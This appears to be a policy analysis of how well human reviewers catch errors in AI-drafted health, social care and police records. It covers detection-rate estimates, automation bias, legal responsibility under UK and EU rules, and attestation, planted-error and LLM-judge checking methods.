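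Time measurements suggest small savings or none. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* compared times for 122 physicians at UC San Diego. The drafts were associated with longer reading times and no change in the time spent replying. In one example, the AI wrote 103 words about a patient's knee and elbow, and the physician sent a 59-word reply. Staff in the New York system answered patients 6.76% faster with drafts, but that figure includes the time messages spent waiting, and staff took slightly more steps per message.

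*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that measured time savings from AI-drafted replies varied across studies, but many clinicians felt less burdened. They may be right even when they save no time, since correcting a text can be less tiring than writing one.

AI may save more time on notes than on messages because notes take longer to write, but checking them takes time too. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* said that proofreading and editing sometimes cancelled out the time saved. According to *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a GP with 20 notes would need an hour and a half, but would have only 90 seconds per note if the clinic left half an hour for editing.

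### How many notes keep an error

A rough calculation can combine coverage and detection. If each flawed draft contains one error, the share of signed notes that still contain an error is:

errors remaining = error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

If the error rate is 31.3% (from the census of three scribes), coverage is 70% (from the Romanian survey) and the detection rate is one-third (from Biro's physicians), reviewers would catch 70% × one-third, or about 23%, of the errors. The other 77% would remain, so about 24 in every 100 signed notes would contain an error, compared with 31 without any review.

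| Drafts with an error | Coverage | Detection rate | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.3% | 30% | One-third | 28.2% |
| 31.3% | 70% | One-third | 24.0% |
| 31.3% | 100% | One-third | 20.9% |
| 31.3% | 70% | 81% | 13.6% |
| 31.3% | 100% | 81% | 5.9% |
| 5.3% (serious errors only) | 70% | One-third | 4.1% |

Senior radiologists in the study by Shen and colleagues detected 81% of the errors, and 5.3% of the UC Davis drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm.

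With the inputs in the second row, better detection helps more than wider coverage. Persuading reviewers to check every draft would keep errors out of only about three more notes in 100, because reviewers would still miss two-thirds of the errors. Raising detection to 81% without changing coverage would keep errors out of about ten more. Wider coverage could matter more in a service where most staff skim. If reviewers checked only 20% of drafts but noticed 80% of the errors in those, each extra percentage point of coverage would remove four times as many errors as an extra point of detection.

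The figure of 24 is an illustration, because its inputs come from very different tasks: notes of mock consultations, hospital letters written with ChatGPT, and replies to patients. A GP who remembers the appointment may well notice more than a third of the errors. The calculation also relies on reviewers correcting everything they notice and on errors being no more common in the drafts they skip. Fewer errors will remain if people check the riskiest drafts most carefully, but more will remain if they skip drafts on their busiest days, when the appointments were also rushed and noisy.

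Assuming one error per note makes the result look better than it should. The census found about 1.5 distinct errors per flawed note. When a note has two errors and the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing each, a full check removes both only one time in nine. If half of the flawed notes had two errors, about 26 signed notes in 100 would still contain at least one error.

Evidence from speech recognition, an older technology, suggests that review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Coverage and the detection rate would each have to be at least that high to achieve this. If reviewers did as well with the notes in the census, only about four in 100 would still contain an error.

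They probably wouldn't do quite so well, because speech recognition often produces visible nonsense, such as the "K9" that should have been a canine tooth, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. But the gap between four notes in 100 and 24 is wide enough that a service could tell which figure it was closer to by comparing a random sample of 100 signed notes with the recordings, if it still had them.

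## When review counts as meaningful, and who answers for a missed error

If 24 in 100 signed notes contain an error, a later reader can't tell them from the other 76 by their signatures. The reader can rely on a signature only if the review had a fair chance of catching the error. Laws and guidance call such a review "meaningful", but seldom explain how to recognise one.

### Five conditions and three kinds of review

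A usable definition of meaningful review has five conditions. The reviewer must have access to the source, such as a fresh memory, a recording or the file, and time to compare the draft with it. The reviewer must also know what the record should contain and how the tool tends to go wrong, and have the authority to reject the draft and write another. Finally, the reviewer must have a real chance of noticing the errors that matter, as shown by tests in which people in the same position catch a good share of them.

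An employer can arrange access, time, competence and authority, but it has to measure how likely reviewers are to notice an error. The clinicians whom Bedi and colleagues tested met the other conditions, yet found only half of the omissions. The detection rate that makes a review meaningful depends on the error. Catching half may be good enough for misspelt street names, but not for missing allergies. A review can also work for one kind of error and be useless for another. A GP may reliably spot a wrong drug, but can't see that a tool describes women's illnesses more vaguely than men's, as Rickman found with one model.

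Social workers who skim a draft for two minutes after a long home visit have a fresh memory of the visit, the right training and the authority to change the text. More time could make their review meaningful.

When a medical secretary reads the note of an appointment she did not attend and cannot replay, she can query a contradiction or an unusual dose. But however carefully she reads, she can't spot a plausible figure that the patient never gave, and more time would do little to help. She is proofreading, and her employer shouldn't record this as a check of accuracy.

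A manager who countersigns an assessment has authority, but may know the client only through the draft. The manager can check whether the evidence in the assessment supports the care plan, but fabricated evidence can support it too. The countersignature may also make the social worker less careful, if they rely on the manager to find mistakes. EU law sets a stricter standard for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, two competent people must independently review a match before anyone acts on it. A manager who listened to part of the recording before reading the draft would come closer to that standard.

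### How a promise of review can protect a poor tool

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it.

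Green argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so rules requiring human oversight don't provide the protection they are meant to. The rules still make the algorithm look safe, and a government may then adopt a tool that it should have improved or rejected. Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green responds that a score has no purpose if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, discretion won't fix the errors and biases that worried the court. AI scribes pose a similar dilemma, since a thorough check can use up the time saved and a quick one gives little protection.

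Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which limits how far the argument applies to AI-written drafts. A GP can check a note against their memory of the consultation, but a judge has no comparable way to check a prediction. Green also claims that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible for risk scores, but not for notes of a conversation the reviewer remembers. It is more plausible for file summaries, because the reviewer has to read the whole file as well as the summary to find omissions.

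The claim about false security applies to drafts of every kind, because it requires only that public bodies approve tools by relying on reviews they have not tested. Ontario's purchasing agency did this when it left doctors to find the AI scribes' errors. Green proposes that an agency publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Green designed this procedure for high-stakes decisions, and it would be burdensome for note-taking. But a council could gather the evidence fairly cheaply by planting errors in drafts and testing whether a few dozen of its staff catch them.

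Meers and colleagues ran an experiment on how much a promise of review reassures carers. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment of care needs. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, an AI scribe wrote a summary, which the social worker checked and corrected. In the last, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording.

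The carers then said how far they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. The table covers four of these statements and shows the percentage of carers who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI summary, reviewed | AI summary, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
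| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

On six of the nine statements, average ratings for the reviewed AI summary did not differ significantly from those for typed notes. Carers still preferred typed notes for privacy and for treating Alex as a person. In written comments, even the most enthusiastic supporters of AI notes wanted people to oversee them, and some carers thought Alex should be able to correct the summary too.

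The sample was not representative of the public, though about half of the carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment. The low ratings are also hard to interpret, because the carers who read about an unreviewed summary learned that the social worker had not checked it, and they may have been reacting partly to the social worker's carelessness. They might also have given low ratings to typed notes that nobody had reread.

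The story also described a good review, and no group read about a two-minute skim. The carers accepted AI notes on the understanding that someone had made sure they were accurate. A council can promise that in a leaflet whatever its staff do in practice, creating the false security that Green describes.

### Who takes the blame

When a missed error harms someone, the reviewer's name is on the record. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

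One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which the press blamed on human error. The operators had shut off pumps that supplied cooling water, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the steam generator. They inferred the level from a tank that stayed full, which misled them. A reviewer who has only the AI draft is in a similar position, because their only evidence of what happened is the draft that contains the error.

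Green describes the same pattern in policing. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they chose to put the system into use.

Paul Michael Garrett applies the idea of the moral crumple zone to social work in Britain, where staff use Microsoft's Copilot and Magic Notes, an AI scribe that more than 40 English councils have piloted. He questions the AI industry's assurance that the human in the loop has the ethical capacity to override the machine. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for the tools' inaccuracies. They added that employers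 and policymakers were not fully reducing the risks, which left frontline staff to manage them alone. The magazine reports no case in which a court or regulator has acted against a social worker over an AI draft.

Defenders of the usual rule can reply that a professional's responsibility for a record is clear and familiar. A consultant who signs a letter that a secretary typed from dictation answers for its contents, as does a social worker who writes up a visit by hand late at night. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), points out that someone exhausted by a large caseload is in no position to reflect on a case while writing notes. Handwritten records have always been prone to error, but the professionals who write them have remained responsible for them.

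With this rule, a person harmed by an error also knows whom to ask. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage. The test result had read "null demyelination", but an AI scribe had dropped "null". The article concludes that no step in the process is obviously anyone's responsibility. Under the usual rule, the clinician who approved the text is responsible. Without such a rule, the hospital and the vendor could blame each other, with the vendor citing how the hospital used the scribe.

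This reply is convincing about who should answer to the patient first, but not about whether that person should answer alone. A consultant can learn a secretary's habits and ask her about an odd sentence, whereas a vendor can update an AI scribe without the consultant noticing. The employer chooses the tool, sets the caseload and decides how long to keep the recording. A social worker who had the recording and an hour to check the draft but didn't is largely responsible for the failure, but the employer should bear much of the blame if it deleted the recording and booked another visit straight away.

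English law already partly divides the consequences of a missed error. An employer is usually liable for damages when an employee's negligence at work harms someone, but a professional regulator judges the individual's fitness to practise, so a social worker's career may be at stake even if the employer pays the compensation. According to Browne Jacobson's summary, the Institute found that social workers assume full responsibility for the tools. This is risky for them while nobody has settled what checking involves, because a regulator could later disagree with a social worker who thought a two-minute read was enough.

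### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mentions automation bias by name. According to Shoosmiths, it requires high-risk systems to let human reviewers understand and monitor them, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them safely. Suppliers carry most of this duty because they must design oversight into the product, which partly answers Elish's concern. But awareness is a weak remedy because, according to evidence Green cites, automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify a system's output.

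Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will now apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These uses include certain ones in public services and benefits, law enforcement, border control and the courts.

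Even then, many AI scribes may fall outside the rules, because the Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. A supplier could argue that a scribe that writes up a benefits interview only prepares material for the official who decides. However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people or that materially influence the outcome of the decision.

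A plain transcript would probably qualify. A summary that a caseworker reads before the file is less likely to qualify, because the caseworker may never consider a fact that is missing from the summary. Shoosmiths does not expect the Act to affect the activities of UK local authorities, but thinks it will influence the design of products sold to them.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

In UK data protection law, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Further restrictions apply if the decision uses health data or other sensitive information. According to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026),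 the rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A parallel test for the police covers only decisions with adverse effects.

The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about particular cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has proposed criteria in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and should review it while it can still be changed. The reviewer should also understand the system's limitations and risks, and consider the data behind the decision. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions would go unreviewed. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final version is expected later in 2026.

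These criteria cover competence and authority well but only partly cover access to the source. They do not set a minimum review time or require evidence that reviewers notice errors, so a service could meet them all with staff who miss two-thirds of the errors.

The larger gap is that the test applies to decisions, and a record often only informs one. Suppose a social worker pastes an unread AI summary into Alex's file, and a week later a manager studies the file and refuses a care package. The decision was not solely automated, because the manager took a real part in it, even though nobody had checked the facts behind it. In a comparable ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the example does not require the manager to check that the clock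 was right.

Alex's lawyer could try arguing that the rules on automated decisions cover the summary itself. The ICO interprets "decision" broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A summariser that labels someone "low risk" arguably reaches such a conclusion, whereas one that reports what people said probably does not. Many organisations already describe their systems as "decision support", according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The label may often be accurate, but it also keeps a tool outside the rules.

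Other duties still apply to the record, including the duty to keep personal data accurate. Shoosmiths also argues that organisations must train reviewers and assess the quality of their work. In its view, a flawed review might technically satisfy the rules on automated decisions but would be unlikely to meet the wider duty of accountability.

Public bodies also have an equality duty that they cannot delegate. In 2020, the Court of Appeal heard a case about a police force whose facial recognition supplier would not release the details needed to test for bias. The court said commercial confidentiality might explain the refusal but did not enable the force to meet its own duty. By the same reasoning, a council should not leave individual social workers to find a gender skew that shows only across hundreds of summaries.

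### When a scribe is a medical device

Medical device law could place more of the burden on vendors, but it does not cover every AI scribe used in the NHS. Under the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (published 29 July 2026), a scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, but an identical scribe is a device if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe is also a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval.

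In all five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. The safety of these products therefore depends heavily on that review, but the device rules do not require anyone to measure how well it works. The guidance also calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risk through design first. Asking a clinician to look out for errors is much like giving a warning, since both depend on someone paying attention.

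On the same day, the MHRA and NHS England wrote to NHS leaders about what the guidance meant for them. They say in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026) that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving AI output before anyone relies on it for patient care. They also expect boards to train staff, monitor risks and consider automation bias, but do not ask them to find out how many errors their clinicians catch.

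The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the burden falls on individual clinicians and trusts instead of being shared within a regulated framework. It also warns that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them, as with the MHRA's own pair of identical scribes. In BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates similarly complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

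Classifying every scribe as a device would only partly address these objections. The law requires outside certification only for devices in class IIa or a higher-risk class, so some scribes might still reach the NHS without independent assessment. Certification could give hospitals better evidence about how often a scribe makes errors, but they would still need to test how many of those errors their own clinicians catch.

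## Whether mandatory review and better design raise detection

An employer whose staff miss errors in AI drafts can require a review, make reviewers confirm they did it, or change the software and the working day to make errors easier to notice. A rule that makes a GP open every note raises coverage, but if she still overlooks a wrong dose, the detection rate stays the same. A tick box that she clicks without reading improves neither coverage nor detection, and makes her easier to blame for errors.

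### Rules that require a review

In England, clinicians must check the notes every time they use an AI scribe, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. They must do so "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" and correct any inaccuracies before the text enters the record. NHS England does not say how long that timeframe is. It does say that if the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the result. This is sensible, because a clinician who speaks only English could not find a translation error.

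NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a companion document for managers who introduce scribes, lists automation bias among the risks to mitigate. Under the guidance, managers should make sure users approve any output before acting on it, train them, and audit clinical documentation continually. An audit could show how many errors remain after sign-off if the auditors have something to compare the notes with.

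Australian guidance is more specific about how to review. In its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care asks clinicians to review every summary, ideally as soon as the consultation ends, and to look for missing information and excessive summarising as well as fabrications. The advice on timing and on what to look for could raise the detection rate as well as coverage, because a fresh memory of the consultation is the best check on many errors and people are more likely to notice gaps when they look for them. The Commission also asks clinicians to look for bias related to the patient's characteristics, which is much harder to do one note at a time.

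In the state of Victoria, the clinician who signs a note remains fully responsible for its accuracy and completeness, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI Scribes* (2025). The department warns that as scribes become more accurate, clinicians may come to rely on them and overlook more of the remaining errors. But its example measures of a scribe's value are documentation time, patient and clinician satisfaction, and how promptly notes are finished. A hospital could do well on all of these while its clinicians overlooked more errors each year.

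Even if staff always follow a review rule, it has a limited effect when they are poor at detecting errors. In the earlier illustration, reviewing every note kept errors out of only about three more notes in 100.

### What an attestation adds

OntarioMD, a digital health organisation, told doctors in Ontario to review their notes, but the approved AI scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had. In May 2026, the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, require vendors to add a control that makes users confirm their review. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with vendors on whether mandatory confirmation would be feasible in future purchases. This leaves doctors who use the 20 vendors already approved without such a control.

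The Auditor General based the recommendation on the inaccuracies in the vendors' test notes, not on evidence that attesting makes doctors read more carefully. The same audit criticises Supply Ontario for relying on vendors' own attestations about privacy and security, because vendors could overstate their compliance. A doctor with ten notes left at the end of a clinic also has a reason to overstate how well she has checked them.

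Studies of other electronic sign-offs offer some indirect evidence. Many physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues sent flawed drafts unchanged, and trainee doctors in the study by Berdahl and colleagues recorded examinations that observers could not confirm. These studies show that people can sign off on text they have not properly checked. Neither compared people who had to make an extra attestation with people who did not, so they do not show that attestations are useless.

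An attestation could work by reminding people to check or by making them afraid of being caught if they don't. Fear seems more likely to work in policing than in general practice. In the United States, the body camera maker Axon sells Draft One, a program that turns a camera's audio into the first draft of a police report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers must type their names under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer who expects a defence lawyer to ask about that statement has a good reason to read the report. A GP who signs 20 notes a day would make a similar statement about 4,000 times a year and would rarely be asked about any of them.

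Officers whose forces keep reports in another company's system have to copy the text across from Draft One. The software lets them copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before it prompts them for the statement. An officer could therefore move 1,250 characters of a 2,500-character draft into a report without attesting to anything.

NHS England suggests that clinicians can end a letter with an attestation to the reader that it "has been reviewed by the health or care professional who takes responsibility" for its content. This is useful to the reader if a clinician types it after checking the letter, but a template that adds it to every letter does so before anyone has read the text.

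An attestation can also mislead managers. If reviewers check 70% of drafts but tick the attestation box for all of them, the employer's records will show 100% coverage. A service could measure the box's effect by introducing it in half of its clinics and comparing signed notes with recordings in both halves. Without such a test, the only certain effect is that a reviewer who misses an error is easier to blame, because they signed a statement that they had looked for errors.

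Reviewers would find it harder to confirm a draft without reading it if they had to enter information rather than tick a box. For example, a GP could enter the dose she prescribed, and the software would compare it with the dose in the draft. This would take longer, so it would suit only a few facts where an error could do serious harm.

### Making errors easier to see

A link from each sentence to the matching part of the recording lets the reviewer replay what someone said. A GP unsure whether the patient's HbA1c was 7.0% or 7.7% could check in seconds instead of searching ten minutes of audio. Draft One offers a simpler version, with the recording and its transcript beside the text. Both make doubts quicker to resolve, so they should help most with figures and names, which reviewers know they are likely to forget.

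Links to the source help less when the reviewer does not already doubt a sentence. In the Korean trial of Care Fish, social workers treated the scribe's citations as a kind of authority, and a reviewer who sees a citation after every sentence may assume the sentences are sound without opening any. Access to the source does not ensure detection either. Clinicians tested by Bedi and colleagues missed half of the omissions even with the source open, though this is only indirect evidence about links, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from.

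A tool could instead start from the transcript and mark every fact missing from the note, but good notes leave out much of what people say. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a simple version of this method, which extracted about 62 facts per consultation and checked each one against the note. It flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore such a tool unless it marked only the missing facts that matter.

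When the audio lacks a detail that the report needs, Draft One inserts a bracketed instruction to add it, and officers cannot submit the report until they remove the instruction. This should help them notice missing details that nobody said aloud, such as the position of a car. It does not help them notice a recorded remark that the model left out, because the model marks only details missing from the audio.

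Software could highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, such as a drug name that the microphone picked up poorly or a statement with no support in the transcript. This could raise the detection rate without giving reviewers more to read, but they may assume that unmarked text has been approved. The prescribing students did this, missing more dangerous medicines when the software failed to flag them than when they had no alerts at all. The value of highlighting therefore depends heavily on how many errors it leaves unmarked.

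Some police forces set Draft One to require a minimum amount of editing before officers can submit a report, and others only recommend it in a pop-up message. The requirement is a poor way to ensure that officers read and revise their drafts, which is the purpose Axon gives for it. For each flawed draft in the message study, several physicians edited the text but left the error in. A minimum also makes officers with accurate drafts find something to change, and rewording a sentence is the quickest way to comply.

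### Deciding first, with enough time and training

Reviewers could write down what they think the record should contain before they see the draft, because they need their own idea of what belongs in it to notice an omission. A GP might list the diagnosis, any change of medicine, new allergies and the plan, then compare her list with the scribe's note. The best support for this is the review by Goddard and colleagues, in which clinicians who had already decided correctly seldom changed their minds when given wrong advice, although they were not checking notes.

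Stanley (2024), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, makes another argument for this order in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. He argues that an officer's memory and the camera's recording should be separate pieces of evidence. If officers first read a draft based on the recording, the draft may change what they remember, and their report then adds little to the video. Stanley suggests that officers dictate their own accounts and let software transcribe and tidy them.

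When officers sign Draft One's standard attestation, they confirm that the report matches their recollection. If the draft has already altered that recollection, an officer could sign an inaccurate report in good faith. Officers can narrate or type their own details before Draft One generates anything, and can produce a draft from narration alone, but this step is optional.

Protected time for review is the most direct way to raise coverage, but its effect on detection is less certain. Clinicians in Bedi's study already averaged more than 11 minutes per review, so more time may not be enough without a better review method.

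Reviewers also need time to check. Councils could reserve part of the time the scribe saves, as Parker proposes, but some tools save none. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one American police department in which officers with the software wrote their reports no faster than officers without it. Where a tool does save time, employers may use it for something else. NHS England describes a team at City Health Care Partnership that sets aside the time gained for education and training, which may well be worthwhile but leaves no more time for checking notes.

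Training is the most common remedy in official guidance and probably the weakest by itself. It may prevent some mistakes, but people who know that a tool can fail can still miss a particular failure. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had just been reminded about the other indicators, and the physicians misled by a language model had taken a course on AI.

Practice with feedback seems more promising than warnings. In the flight simulator, students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, although this was only a correlation. An employer could give new users of a scribe ten drafts with hidden errors, then show them which ones they missed. A social worker might learn from this that she tends to overlook changes of speaker, which she could not learn from a general warning about automation bias. As a simpler source of examples, the Australian Commission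 on Safety and Quality in Health Care proposes that clinicians note good and bad summaries as they come across them and discuss them with colleagues, though these discussions can cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

### Planted errors in live use

Draft One, a police report software product, has a setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts during everyday use. Officers cannot submit or copy a draft until they have removed the errors. An earlier edition of Axon's guide gives the example of an international spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The errors appear only after the officer accepts the draft, so an officer who read the preview carefully has to read the text again.

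Each police force decides whether to switch the setting on. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding in 2024 that most agencies said they would not use it. By May 2026, some organisations had configured it, according to Axon's guide, which gave no number. Forces have switched off other restrictions. Draft One's default settings excluded incidents involving arrests or felonies (serious crimes), but Axon executives said most agencies then using it had extended it to all incidents.

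An officer who finds the planted sentences about squirrels has at least looked over the page, which an attestation cannot establish. But finding them does not show that the officer would detect a realistic error, because an absurd sentence stands out even to someone who is barely reading. The same officer could delete the squirrels and leave in a sentence that attributes the driver's words to the passenger. The final report also will not show whether the officer missed a planted error at first, because the software blocks the report until the errors are gone and the officer can go back and look for them.

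Planted errors would measure detection only if they resembled real ones, such as a changed dose, a missing allergy or a suspicion recorded as a fact. The software would record where it planted each error and log whether the error was still there when the reviewer first tried to sign. It would then reveal the error and block sign-off until the reviewer had corrected it. This would avoid the main danger of planting errors in real patients' notes, which is that they could remain there. Reviewers would also get immediate feedback, and seeing errors more often should make them more alert.

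A council could plant enough errors to estimate a team's detection rate, but not an individual's. If a team of 25 social workers each received one planted error a month, the council would have 100 results after four months. If they caught 60 of the 100, the true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 69%. That is precise enough to tell whether the team is closer to the 33% of Biro's physicians or the 81% of the senior radiologists. Each social worker would have only four results, which is far too few to judge individual performance, so they would be a poor basis for discipline.

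This approach makes reviewers spend time on errors that their employer created, and some will resent being tested. A plausible false statement may also affect a witness's memory even after it is removed, which is a serious objection in policing and possibly in child protection. For those records, the council or force could use mock cases instead.

### Software that checks the draft

A second language model, which researchers call a judge, can also check a draft. It is given the transcript and the note and told to look for errors. Judges are cheap enough to run on every note, whereas few services could pay a second person to do the same. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested judges on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except that one contained a single known error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202.

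Employees of Composo, the firm behind the census of three scribes, wrote the paper, and the firm could gain if buyers conclude that ordinary judges fail and a more elaborate method works. But the team published a poor result for the judge Composo itself uses, and released the benchmark, the prompts and every judgement so that others can check them.

The team first tried eight versions of a judge that reads the whole note and gives a single verdict. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only for unsupported content or also for missing content, whether it produced a yes or no or a score out of ten, and whether it was run once or eight times. For each version, the team calculated how often the judge rated the flawed note below its sound counterpart, counting each tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

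The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The team's explanation is that the model can compare an invented sentence with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no sentence to compare. Human reviewers in the planted-error studies did not clearly share this weakness.

These scores also overstate how well a judge would work in a hospital, where there is no error-free copy of a note to compare it with. The judge would have to assess each note alone, flagging the flawed ones and passing the sound ones. When tested this way, the best of the scored versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

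Better instructions did not solve the problem of undetected omissions. The judge that Composo uses came with an instruction not to count omissions as errors, and deleting that instruction did not help. Replacing it with an explicit request to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of sound notes. The team then had software rewrite the prompts and keep the best ones. The gains disappeared when the team tested those prompts on consultations the software had not used.

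The team made more progress by having the checker first list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note. This replaced the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

The team built two checkers that work in this way. In the first, one model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each remaining fact in the note. This checker flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. The second checker does everything in one long prompt, with a lot of computing time for reasoning. It scores the note and flags any score below ten.

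The table applies the results to 1,000 notes, assuming that 154 of them have an omission, which is the share in the census.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 notes | False alarms per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note score, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% | 13 | 55 |
| Whole-note yes or no, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% | 65 | 272 |
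| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 38 | 23 |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 57 | 52 |

A judge that raises 272 false alarms to find 65 omissions would waste a lot of time. With either fact-list checker, at least half of the flags would be correct. Both checkers also did better on omissions graded critical. The one with separate steps caught 39.7% of these, and the one with a single prompt caught 58.9%.

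Flags from the system with separate steps also name the missing fact and quote the transcript, so the reviewer can add the allergy in a few seconds. The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note but returns only a number, so the reviewer has to search the whole note for a gap that may not exist.

Both checkers still miss most omissions. If the first examined 1,000 notes, it would leave 939 unflagged, and 116 of those would contain an omission. That is 12.4%, compared with 15.4% of all the notes. A GP who assumed that an unflagged note was complete would be wrong almost as often as if she had assumed the same without running the checker.

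They are especially poor at finding a fact that is missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere. For example, a note might leave an examination finding out of the examination section but mention it in the diagnosis. The separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions of this type, and the single prompt caught four. People may miss these omissions too, in which case neither check would reliably catch what the other missed.

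One objection to these results is that the benchmark favours checkers that list facts from transcripts, because the team built it the same way. The team answers that the simple method with 62 facts, which used different prompts, ranked pairs about as well as its own system. It also had a doctor assess ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts, without knowing which verdict came from which. The doctor's verdict matched that of the separate steps every time. However, ten notes is a small sample, and the doctor was one of the authors.

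A stronger reason for caution is that the single prompt's rule failed on 261 notes from real scribes in the census. Only 55.8% of the notes with no verified error scored ten, so the rule would have wrongly flagged the other 44.2%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the prompt again did better than the ordinary judges. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes, and would first need some that people had carefully checked.

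Clinicians may also disagree with the grades. The doctor on the team reviewed ten facts flagged as missing and at first agreed that only one was critical, although all ten mattered clinically. With more context, the doctor agreed on six. Reviewers who see too many flags that look minor may start dismissing them all.

### Whether a second checker makes people check less

A machine checker helps only if the errors it finds outnumber those that reviewers stop finding because they rely on it. If reviewers correct every omission that the checker flags, the share caught is:

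omissions caught = share flagged + (1 − share flagged) × detection rate for the rest

Experiments on automation bias suggest how far reviewers' detection of errors might fall. In two of them, detection of what the machine missed fell by roughly half, from 71% to 39% among breast-screening readers and from about 51% to 22% among prescribing students.

The next table uses the fact-list checker with separate steps, which flags 24.6% of omissions.

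| Omissions the reviewer catches alone | With the checker, if the reviewer checks as before | With the checker, if the reviewer's detection of the rest halves |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 50% | 37% |
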